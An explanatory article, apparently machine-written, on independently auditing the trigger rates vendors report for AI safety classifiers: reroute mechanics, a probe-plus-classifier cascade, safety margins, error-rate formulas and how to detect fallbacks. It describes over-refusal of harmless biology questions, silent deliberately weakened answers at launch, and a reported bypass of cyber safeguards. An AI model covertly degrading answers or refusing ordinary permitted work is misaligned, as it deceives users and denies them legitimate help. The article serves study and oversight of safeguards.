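# Independently auditing the trigger rates vendors report for their safety classifiers

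## How a safety classifier reroutes a request

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model it guards, that reads users' requests or the model's replies and flags those that might be harmful. Companies that offer AI models to the public run these classifiers largely to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. When a classifier flags a request or reply, the company's system either blocks the reply or reroutes the request, which means sending it to a different, usually less capable model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a reroute a "fallback". Both blocks and reroutes count as triggers.

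Safety classifiers miss some harmful requests and stop some harmless ones, such as a student's homework question about viruses. Vendors publish how often their classifiers trigger, but only they have the full logs, so outsiders have to check those rates against partial evidence.

### One question through the system

In June 2026, in the week of Claude Fable 5's release, a writer asked the model "What is protein?" and cited the question in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* as an example of strict filtering. Fable 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, but the two have different safeguards.

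Suppose a user types the question into the Claude app. Classifiers run on every request, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* they check everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. Attaching a virology paper to the same question therefore changes the input. The classifier gives the input a score that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm, and the system compares that score with a threshold the vendor has chosen. If the score is below the threshold, Fable answers and the user notices nothing, but if it is above, the classifier triggers.

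When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it made most requests related to biology and chemistry fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. In the app, the system re-runs the request on the weaker model in the same conversation, shows a notice, and labels the reply with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back by hand, so one trigger can lead to many replies from that model. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or resend it elsewhere.

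Where a flagged request goes depends on the model, the topic and the product. In most Claude applications, cybersecurity requests flagged on Fable 5.2, the newest Fable as of December 2026, go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, has its own classifiers, which follow the same two routes and also send a narrow set of requests about building frontier language models to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Businesses that use the models through the API, the interface for building a model into other software, get a refusal when a request is flagged unless they have set up a fallback.

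OpenAI chose a different design for GPT-5.6, a generation before its current GPT-6 models. There, a flag triggered another automated check, which delayed the reply. The reply continued if it passed; otherwise, the user saw a message that the content could not be shown. OpenAI sometimes gave the user the option to retry on a faster, less capable model. If an account sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI could also apply the extra checks to every request from that account for a while, whatever the topic. The question "What is protein?" might then get an immediate answer on one account and a delayed one on another. Anthropic also considers what it calls account trust signals, which complicates any test that uses a single account.

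### The two-stage cascade

Running a capable classifier over every exchange takes a lot of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this computation in a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first stage is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to produce a score. This adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. The system smooths the score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word in a harmless sentence does not trigger the probe.

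The second stage runs only when the probe's score passes a first threshold. The second stage is a separate language model, fine-tuned from the small Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45, and uses the result to determine whether the exchange goes ahead. Scoring continues while the reply is being written, so a refusal can come before the first word or partway through.

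A first-stage flag therefore sends the exchange for closer review without the user knowing, and does not yet count as a trigger. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic compares this step to passing a doubtful case up to a manager.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without its verdicts taking effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the system as a whole refused 0.05% of queries. That is roughly 5,500 escalations and 50 refusals per 100,000 queries, so treating the escalation rate as the trigger rate would overstate it by a factor of about 110. The similar-looking figure that Anthropic gave for Fable 5 at launch, "less than 5% of sessions", counts triggers and is unrelated to the 5.5%.

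The second stage is particularly important for benign science questions. In an earlier experiment with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar, later cascade for Opus 5, in which a probe runs on every request and passes flagged exchanges to a second stage.

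### The threshold and the safety margin

Vendors can set a classifier's threshold to hit a target trigger rate. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues picked the threshold that made a classifier refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The trigger rate also depends on who is using the system, so two systems set up this way refused different shares, 0.073% and 0.038%, on Anthropic's own traffic.

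Benign and harmful requests overlap in their scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more benign ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger "on a set of requests that we know are likely benign", a band it calls the safety margin. One reason is that classifiers miss some harmful requests, so a request that only just looks harmless may not be. The other is that many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) work only narrowly, so with a wide margin a minor one may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

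On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on which it bases the training data, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's testing. Everyday health and classroom questions should now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus 5. Retraining differs from raising the threshold because a better classifier can separate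 benign and harmful scores more clearly, which lets more benign requests through without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. However, the 85% figure covers only fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many more harmful requests, if any, now get through.

An audit also has to settle whose definition of "benign" it is using before it counts errors. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. It intends to block the first two, blocks a large fraction of the third as part of the safety margin, and regards blocks in the benign band as likely false positives. If a security consultant hired to break into a client's network asks for help, the request falls in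 the high-risk band, so a trigger is correct by Anthropic's rules but a mistake from the consultant's point of view. A vaccine researcher with a virology question is in the same position. Two careful people could therefore report quite different numbers of errors from the same logs.

### The error rates

Once that line is drawn, every request falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented for illustration.

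| | Harmful requests | Benign requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 180 | 499 | 679 |
| Did not trigger | 20 | 99,301 | 99,321 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The 180 harmful requests that triggered the classifier are true positives, and the 499 benign ones are false positives. The 20 harmful requests that got through are false negatives. The trigger rate is the share of all requests that trigger the classifier (679 out of 100,000, or 0.68%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that trigger it (499 out of 99,800, or 0.5%). The false share of triggers is the fraction of triggers caused by benign requests (499 out of 679, or 73%).

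Because harmful requests are so rare, almost three-quarters of this classifier's triggers are mistakes, even though it stops only one benign request in 200. Suppose the vendor widens the safety margin, so that the classifier catches 190 harmful requests instead of 180 and the false-positive rate rises to 2%. The classifier would then stop ten more harmful requests and 1,497 more benign ones, and 91% of its triggers would be mistakes.

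The rates are linked by a short formula. Let *p* be the share of all requests that are harmful, *D* the share of harmful requests that trigger, and *F* the false-positive rate. Then

trigger rate = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

A vendor that publishes only the trigger rate leaves the other three quantities unknown. By the formula, the false-positive rate *F* cannot exceed the trigger rate divided by (1 − *p*). When harmful requests are rare, *F* is therefore at most slightly above the trigger rate, but the formula sets no such limit on the false share.

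Anthropic's own publications describe the 0.05% refusal rate differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, harmful and benign together, whereas Anthropic's summary of the paper calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If harmful queries are rare, the summary's wording at worst overstates the false-positive rate. But readers can't tell from either version whether most of the 50 refusals in every 100,000 queries were mistaken or justified.

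An outsider can measure the false-positive rate directly by sending only questions known to be harmless, which removes *p* and *D* from the problem. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* does this with academic multiple-choice questions and calculates the fraction refused. It warns that the classifier runs on the vendor's servers and may change even when the model does not, so each measurement applies only to the date it was taken.

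### Who holds which records

Users see only the triggers on their own requests, and only when the vendor discloses them. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic replaced this with a visible reroute after protests.

A business customer on the API has better records. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refused request comes back with a marker and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the customer has switched on Anthropic's server-side fallback, the response also names the model that answered and lists each attempt. A company can use these records to calculate its own trigger rate by category, but ordinary error monitoring will miss refusals because they carry the same status code as successful replies. After a reroute, the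 API may also send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, and those turns show no new refusal. The documented fields do not include the classifier's score, and the records cover only one customer, whose traffic may be very different from other customers' traffic.

The vendor can observe traffic across all customers. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services, partly to find false positives. Some eligible customers are exempt, so Anthropic does not retain their data. Even complete logs are not enough to determine the error rates, because they record that the classifier triggered but not whether it was right to. A person or another automated system still has to review the exchanges and sort them into the columns of the table.

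### Why the rates matter

A false positive leaves the user with a weaker answer or none, and sometimes the user is still charged. Anthropic bills for refusals in certain categories, including biology, even when the model has produced no output. It justifies this by the low volume of false positives that its own measurements showed in those categories as of September 2026.

People who judge how useful a model is also need the trigger rates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. A buyer therefore gets a mixture of the two levels of performance, in proportions that depend on the buyer's work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them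 to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Judging whether a safeguard is proportionate requires knowing both how much harm it prevents and how much legitimate work it obstructs. Anthropic reported that in over 99% of cases, the classifier it introduced in July blocks the technique Amazon found. It gave no figure for the legitimate work obstructed, saying only that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often.

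## What the published trigger rates count

Anthropic has published trigger rates for some of its safety classifiers and has reported the percentages by which triggers fell after updates. The rates range from 0.05% to at most 5%, but ranking them by size would be misleading because some are percentages of queries and others are percentages of sessions. A session is one continuous conversation or piece of work, and may contain a single question or hundreds of requests.

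| Published | Figure | Unit of count | Period | Surfaces | Benign and harmful use separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Constitutional Classifiers | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | Conversations, in a sample of 5,000 | Not given in the announcement | Claude.ai, free and Pro plans | Not clearly |
| 2026, Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% refused | Queries | 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 traffic, no breakdown | No |
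| June 2026, Fable 5 launch | Less than 5% with a fallback | Sessions | "Early data" | No breakdown | No |
| August 2026, Fable 5 biology update | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fallbacks before and after | Anthropic's testing, no dates | All product surfaces | Anthropic's descriptions differ |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Interventions per session | Expected change from Fable 5 | Claude Code | No |

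All of these figures come from Anthropic and predate Fable 5.2, the newest Fable. Other vendors' systems are designed differently, so their trigger rates need to count different things. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for instance, a flag could delay a reply, block it or lead to an optional retry on a weaker model. A trigger rate for that system would have to specify whether it counts replies that arrived late but intact.

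### Two figures for Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers, the first generation of the system that Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt as a two-stage cascade. Anthropic compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the classifiers, using a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, equivalent to 19 extra refusals in the sample. This increase was not statistically significant.

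That means the 95% margin of error around 0.38 included zero. Anthropic calculated symmetrical margins, so this one must also have reached at least 0.76. The data were therefore compatible with classifiers that added no refusals and with classifiers that added twice as many as Anthropic observed.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited the same number as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic". An increase in refusals excludes requests the model would have refused anyway, whereas a refusal rate normally includes them. The paper also omits the caveat about significance.

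Cunningham and colleagues report an 87% fall, measured from the 0.38% to the 0.05% that their new system refused. In their own comparison of systems, however, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, so the fall to 0.05% is only about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed far more computing power, and testers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

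The units also differ. Anthropic drew its 2025 sample from conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each conversation had five queries and each query triggered independently, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.25% of conversations. That is much closer to 0.38%, so the change of unit could explain a large part of the apparent fall.

### The Fable 5 launch figure

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it cited "early data" showing that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". Anthropic also wrote in its launch material that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Both statements give only an upper limit, so the true rate could have been 4.9% or 1%. "On average" could mean the share of all sessions pooled together or the average of individual users' rates, and the two can differ widely if heavy users trigger the classifiers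 more often than others.

Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so the data almost certainly didn't come from ordinary public use. Early customers and staff may have asked Fable 5 for different things than the public later did. The figure also predates the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in July, so the 5% ceiling may not have held after that.

The launch figure probably also left out the silent downgrades of some requests about advanced AI development, which Fortune (2026) reported that week. Anthropic's launch post lists three areas in which the classifiers cause a fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It also says users will be told of every fallback. The silent downgrades fit neither statement, so a session that contained one could still have counted as having "no fallback".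 Once Anthropic made the downgrades visible, the fallback count could rise even if the classifier flagged the same requests as before.

Later announcements give changes instead of rates. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic tells Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5. It gives no starting rate, so this could be a fall from 10 interventions per 100 sessions to 4, or from 1 to 0.4.

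### Similar-looking figures and missing traffic

Some other percentages look like trigger rates but measure different systems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1% false-positive rate on Fable 5. After each reply, its monitor prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation and give it a priority for human review. Because the assessment comes after the reply, a false alarm does not reroute the user's request. At that false-positive rate, the monitor catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. The 78% measures agreement with another automated system, so that system's mistakes affect the figure.

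The system card for Fable 5.1, which describes Anthropic's safety tests, includes a table of "over-refusals". On Claude.ai, the model refused 0.34% of benign prompts on sensitive topics. It refused none through the API. Anthropic ran these tests without the production classifiers, so the figures count only refusals by the model itself. They would not include a harmless question that triggers the biology classifier.

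A vendor's count can also miss whole streams of traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. An internal setting had switched off logging as well as blocking, so a trigger rate calculated from Anthropic's classifier logs for those months would leave these exchanges out. The exchanges came from contractors, not customers, so the gap is limited evidence about ordinary users, but an auditor still can't assume the logs contain all the traffic that reached a model.

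Large customers may create a different gap because, under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrangement, customers store their data in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic could still count triggers on their traffic, but the customers would be the ones to learn which were mistakes.

### From sessions to requests and users

A classifier that triggers in few sessions can still trigger at least once for most regular users. If it triggers in 5% of sessions, and sessions are independent, the probability that a user completes 20 sessions without a trigger is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The probability of at least one trigger is therefore about 64%.

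Converting a per-session trigger rate to a per-request rate lowers it. Suppose each session has 20 requests, each with the same independent probability *q* of triggering the classifier. The probability of at least one trigger in a session is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰. For a per-session rate of 5%, *q* is about 0.26%, or one request in 390.

Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. In the extreme case, 5% of users trigger the classifier in every session and everyone else never does. The session rate is still 5%, but only 5% of users ever see a trigger, compared with 64% over 20 sessions if triggers were independent. In a less extreme case, a tenth of users trigger it in 41% of their sessions and the rest in 1%. The overall rate is still 5%, and about 26% of users see at least one trigger in 20 sessions. A biologist in the group that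 triggers often would find the model barely usable, while most other users would have little to complain about.

The rate per request depends on how many requests trigger the classifier in each affected session. If exactly one of the 20 requests in every affected session triggers it, the rate per request is 0.25%, and if all 20 do, it is 5%. The published session rate would be the same in both cases.

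In the Claude app, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a reroute. If the classifier triggers halfway through a 20-request session, the weaker model writes about half of the replies. If this happens in 5% of sessions, the weaker model writes about 2.5% of all replies, even though only 0.25% of requests triggered the classifier. Measuring how often users get the weaker model therefore requires the share of replies, which neither the per-session nor the per-request rate gives.

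At the same rate of 0.26% per request, a coding session with 200 requests would have a 40% chance of at least one trigger, compared with 5% for a chat of 20 requests. A higher session rate on Claude Code than on Claude.ai could therefore reflect longer sessions, and would not prove that the classifier is more likely to trigger on a programmer's request.

The same conversion narrows the gap between Anthropic's two best-known figures. The ceiling of 5% of sessions for Fable 5 is a hundred times the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues reported. But at 20 independent requests per session, 0.05% of queries corresponds to about 1% of sessions, so the ceiling is about five times the converted rate. The two systems also differ in scope, since Fable 5's launch classifiers covered cybersecurity, distillation and most ordinary biology as well as weapons.

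### From a trigger rate to false positives

Let *T* be the trigger rate, *h* the harmful share of requests, *s* the share of harmful requests that trigger the classifier, and *f* the false-positive rate. The formula from the previous section, which adds the triggers on harmful requests to those on benign ones, then reads:

*T* = *h*·*s* + (1 − *h*)·*f*

An outsider who knows only *T* can rearrange this to find the limits on *f*:

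*f* = (*T* − *h*·*s*) / (1 − *h*)

Because *s* cannot exceed 1, *f* has a lower limit of (*T* − *h*) / (1 − *h*) as well as the upper limit of *T* / (1 − *h*). With hypothetical values of *T* = 4% and *h* = 0.1%, the false-positive rate is between 3.90% and 4.00%, however well the classifier catches harmful requests. When harmful requests are this rare, the trigger rate and the overall false-positive rate are nearly equal.

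The false share of triggers follows from the same formula. Benign triggers make up (1 − *h*)·*f* of all requests, so their share of triggers is

false share = 1 − *h*·*s* / *T*

If the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests, the false share is 1 − (0.001 × 0.99) / 0.04, or about 97.5%. In 100,000 requests, the classifier would trigger 4,000 times, 99 of them on harmful requests and 3,901 on benign ones.

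The assumption about *s* makes little difference here. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught virtually all the harmful cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's own test set. Disguised requests would presumably get past them more often, but even if the classifiers caught only half of the harmful requests, the false share would rise only from 97.5% to 98.8%.

The assumption about *h* matters much more. If 2% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, the false share would be about 50%. The false share is especially sensitive to *h* when the trigger rate is low. At *T* = 0.05% and *s* = 99%, it falls from about 80% to about 21% if the number of harmful requests per 10,000 rises from one to four.

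A low overall trigger rate is also compatible with a high false-positive rate within one topic. Suppose *T* is 4% and biology makes up 3% of requests. The classifier could stop every biology request, including every harmless one, for a false-positive rate of 100% in biology, and this would contribute only three percentage points to *T*. In general, if a topic's share of traffic is *w*, its own trigger rate can be as high as *T* / *w*, or 100% when *w* is smaller than *T*. If biology made up 10% of requests, its trigger rate could be at most 40%.

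This is close to what happened at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and could still truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, because most sessions were about something else.

### Which triggers count as mistakes

The formula requires every request to be either harmful or benign, but the four categories that Anthropic uses for cybersecurity do not divide so neatly:

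| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as the safety margin |
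| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

Suppose that of 100 triggers, 5 are on prohibited requests, 25 on high-risk ones, 40 on low-risk ones and 30 on benign ones. An auditor who counts only the triggers on benign requests as mistakes will find 30 false positives, while one who also counts those on low-risk requests, which Anthropic does not consider highly concerning, will find 70. If 20 of the 25 high-risk requests came from security professionals with permission to test the systems, the users would count 90.

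Most of the disagreement over false positives is about blocks inside the safety margin, which stop harmless requests but do what the vendor intended. Anthropic's own usage varies. In August, it described false positives in biology as very low-risk requests "that fall within the classifier's safety margin", which counts deliberate blocks as errors. The September system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which, on a strict reading, excludes deliberate blocks.

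The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion a reader draws from a trigger rate, even when the logs are the same. In the earlier example, with *T* at 4%, a harmful share of 0.1% made 97.5% of triggers false. Suppose instead that the vendor has decided to block a whole subject, so that requests it wants to stop make up 3% of traffic. If *h* is this share and *s* is still 99%, only about 26% of triggers are false.

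Whether a trigger counts as an error under the vendor's policy can also change over time. In June, Anthropic's rules covered nearly all biology, so Fable 5 was supposed to reroute even a harmless question like "What is protein?" After the August update, the same reroute would have been an error by Anthropic's rules as well as by the user's. In cybersecurity, the line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding depends on what other widely available models can do, so some requests should change category when a competitor releases a stronger model.

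The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 combines a change in policy with a change in accuracy. Anthropic attributes it to fewer false positives in the summary of its announcement, but the detailed section gives it as the reduction in all cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Anthropic says the reduction came partly from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5's policy blocked some of those searches on purpose. Those blocks were correct under that policy, so removing them lowers the number of interventions without removing any errors. Searches of compiled programs without source code still trigger the classifier because Anthropic considers them more useful to attackers.

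Anthropic also ran a test that comes closer to measuring errors alone. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each classifier blocked. These sessions are all supposed to be benign, so any block counts as a false positive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The result still depends on how a language model interpreted Anthropic's policy, and Opus users may have been doing different work from Fable users.

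### Working backwards from the August biology update

The 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August applied across its products. Anthropic also reportedly measured the fall in fallbacks from all categories combined on four surfaces: 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (its agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the API platform. These percentages are reductions, not fallback rates. The 67% means that for every 100 fallbacks on Claude.ai before the update, there were 33 afterwards.

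An outsider can combine the two sets of figures to estimate *b*, the share of a surface's fallbacks that biology caused before the update. This share can't be worked out from the total alone. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on that surface and all other fallbacks stayed the same, total fallbacks fell by 0.85 × *b*, so *b* is the reported fall in the total divided by 0.85. On Claude.ai this is 0.67 / 0.85, or about 79%.

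| Surface | Fall in total fallbacks | Biology's share before the update | Biology's share after it | Share before, if other fallbacks rose 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% | 81% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% | 28% |
| API platform | 7% | 8% | 1% | 18% |

The differences between surfaces are plausible because people ask a chat app about their health and homework, while programmers and businesses send more requests that could look like cybersecurity work. On these estimates, about 80% of fallbacks on Claude Code and 92% on the API platform had causes other than biology, so even a perfect biology classifier would have made little difference there.

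The estimates are fairly robust for Claude.ai but less so for the API platform. Biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%, so if other fallbacks stayed the same, biology must have caused at least 67% of the Claude.ai total. The last column of the table instead assumes that other fallbacks rose by 10%. This barely changes the Claude.ai estimate but more than doubles the one for the API platform, where the reported fall is small enough for a modest change in other fallbacks to distort it. Other fallbacks would have stayed nearly constant if Anthropic replayed the same stored traffic through the old and new classifiers, but they might have changed if it compared two different weeks.

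The 85% may also have varied by surface. Claude.ai users probably ask more of the everyday health questions that the update was meant to let through, while API customers may include more laboratories, whose requests still fall back. If biology fallbacks fell by only 40% on Claude Code, for example, biology would have caused about 43% of fallbacks there instead of 20%.

It is also unclear which requests the 85% covers. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If the narrower description is right, and fallbacks on professional biology stayed the same, the 79% for Claude.ai covers only elementary and medical questions. Such harmless questions would then have caused about four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai before the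 update, and professional biology would have raised biology's total share further.

None of these figures gives the actual number of fallbacks. Applying the 67% reduction to the 5% launch ceiling doesn't show that fewer than 1.7% of Claude.ai sessions now fall back. The ceiling refers to sessions on unspecified surfaces in June, and the reduction refers to fallbacks, several of which can occur in one session. The cybersecurity classifier had also changed in between. To calculate a current rate, an outsider would need the number of sessions and the number with at least one fallback, for the same surface and period.

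## Telling from outside that a reroute has happened

To estimate a trigger rate, outsiders must first be able to recognise a single trigger. This is fairly easy when the vendor declares it with an on-screen notice or a code in the API's reply. Otherwise, outsiders usually have to judge from the text of the replies alone whether another model wrote them.

### What vendors declare

The signal depends on how the user reaches the model.

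| Route to the model | Signal when the classifier triggers | How a count can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | A notice naming the model that took over | Later replies from the weaker model are not new triggers |
| Claude interfaces with a fixed fallback | An event in the session's log | Users who don't keep the log lose the record |
| Anthropic's API, default setting | A refusal, usually with a category | Ordinary error monitoring misses it |
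| Anthropic's API, fallback switched on | A reply from the fallback model, with a list of attempts | The refusal's category disappears |
| OpenAI's API, cybersecurity checks | An error with the code "cyber_policy" | One suspension can produce many errors |

On Anthropic's API, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the customer asked for a fallback in that request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that no setting turns on fallback for a whole account or session. A program might request a fallback when the user sends a new message but not when the user presses "retry", because different parts of the code build the two requests. The same classifier decision would then appear as a reroute in one case and a refusal in the other, so an auditor has to count both.

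When fallback is on, the response contains a marker where the second model took over, but later turns that the API sends straight to the fallback model have no marker. Developers who receive the reply as a stream, a few words at a time, also get no switch event if the classifier triggers before the first word. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the response's list of attempts, "usage.iterations", instead. The list also covers sessions with several AI agents working together. In Claude Code, for example, only the sub-agent that hit the refusal moves to the weaker model, so a single session can mix replies from both models.

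An auditor who counts every reply from the fallback model will overstate the number of triggers, because some turns go straight to that model without a classifier declining them. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps the information needed to avoid this error. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model the tester requested, which one answered and how many requests the fallback served. It stores an empty list of handoffs for a turn that went straight to the fallback.

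When a fallback model answers, Anthropic's API does not report which category of refusal caused the switch. An auditor who wants to know why requests trigger the classifier should therefore leave fallback off, and one who wants to know what users receive should switch it on.

With rerouting off, refusals can lower a model's benchmark score. By default, Inspect passes a refusal on for scoring like any other answer, and it typically scores zero, as a failed attempt would. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall. If those trials had scored zero, it could have scored at most 79.1%, below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scored by itself. Testers can avoid this by setting Inspect to report an error whenever a model refuses.

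OpenAI's API gives a less specific signal. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic looks suspicious often enough can temporarily lose access to the company's specialist cybersecurity models, and requests then return the "cyber_policy" error. Harmless requests presumably fail too during the suspension, so one decision to suspend access could produce a thousand errors. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can get the same code for a single suspicious request. The code therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI flagged the request or had already suspended the customer's access. Error counts from the API are also weak evidence about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which has different safeguards and was the subject of a separate dispute over reroutes in February 2026.

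### How a biomedical study misread the model name

An auditor can use a declared signal only if they know what it should look like. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026), Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues reported 1,945 refusals from Fable 5 on the API. Anthropic's launch material had described flagged queries as falling back to Opus 4.8, so the team expected the field that names the answering model to show Opus 4.8. It showed "claude-fable-5" every time, and they concluded that refusals did not route to a fallback model.

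Okonkwo and colleagues were right about their own requests, but their result does not contradict Anthropic's documentation. They describe sending each question as a single message and do not mention switching fallback on. Without fallback, the API should return a refusal under Fable 5's name, because no other model is involved. Repeating a few dozen of the refused questions with fallback on would have tested the documented mechanism directly.

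Their other evidence also fits the documentation. On one benchmark, 266 of 305 refused responses were empty and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply before the first word or partway through, which would produce both kinds of response.

Okonkwo and colleagues were more careful about the cause. They treated the model name as a "best-effort signal" and wrote that they could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible for the refusals. The refusal category could have largely answered that question, since "bio" identifies a block by that classifier, but they don't list it among the fields they logged. They also counted any reply containing certain stock phrases as a refusal, so their count could include cases where the model itself declined. None of this undermines their main finding that Fable 5 refused many ordinary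 medical questions.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that a different model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had announced that it would do this, but not that it had started. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, the company would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer, had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

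On 27 September, a user posted on X that ChatGPT was switching models without notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley said the trigger was "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader than acute distress. The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Turley also said OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

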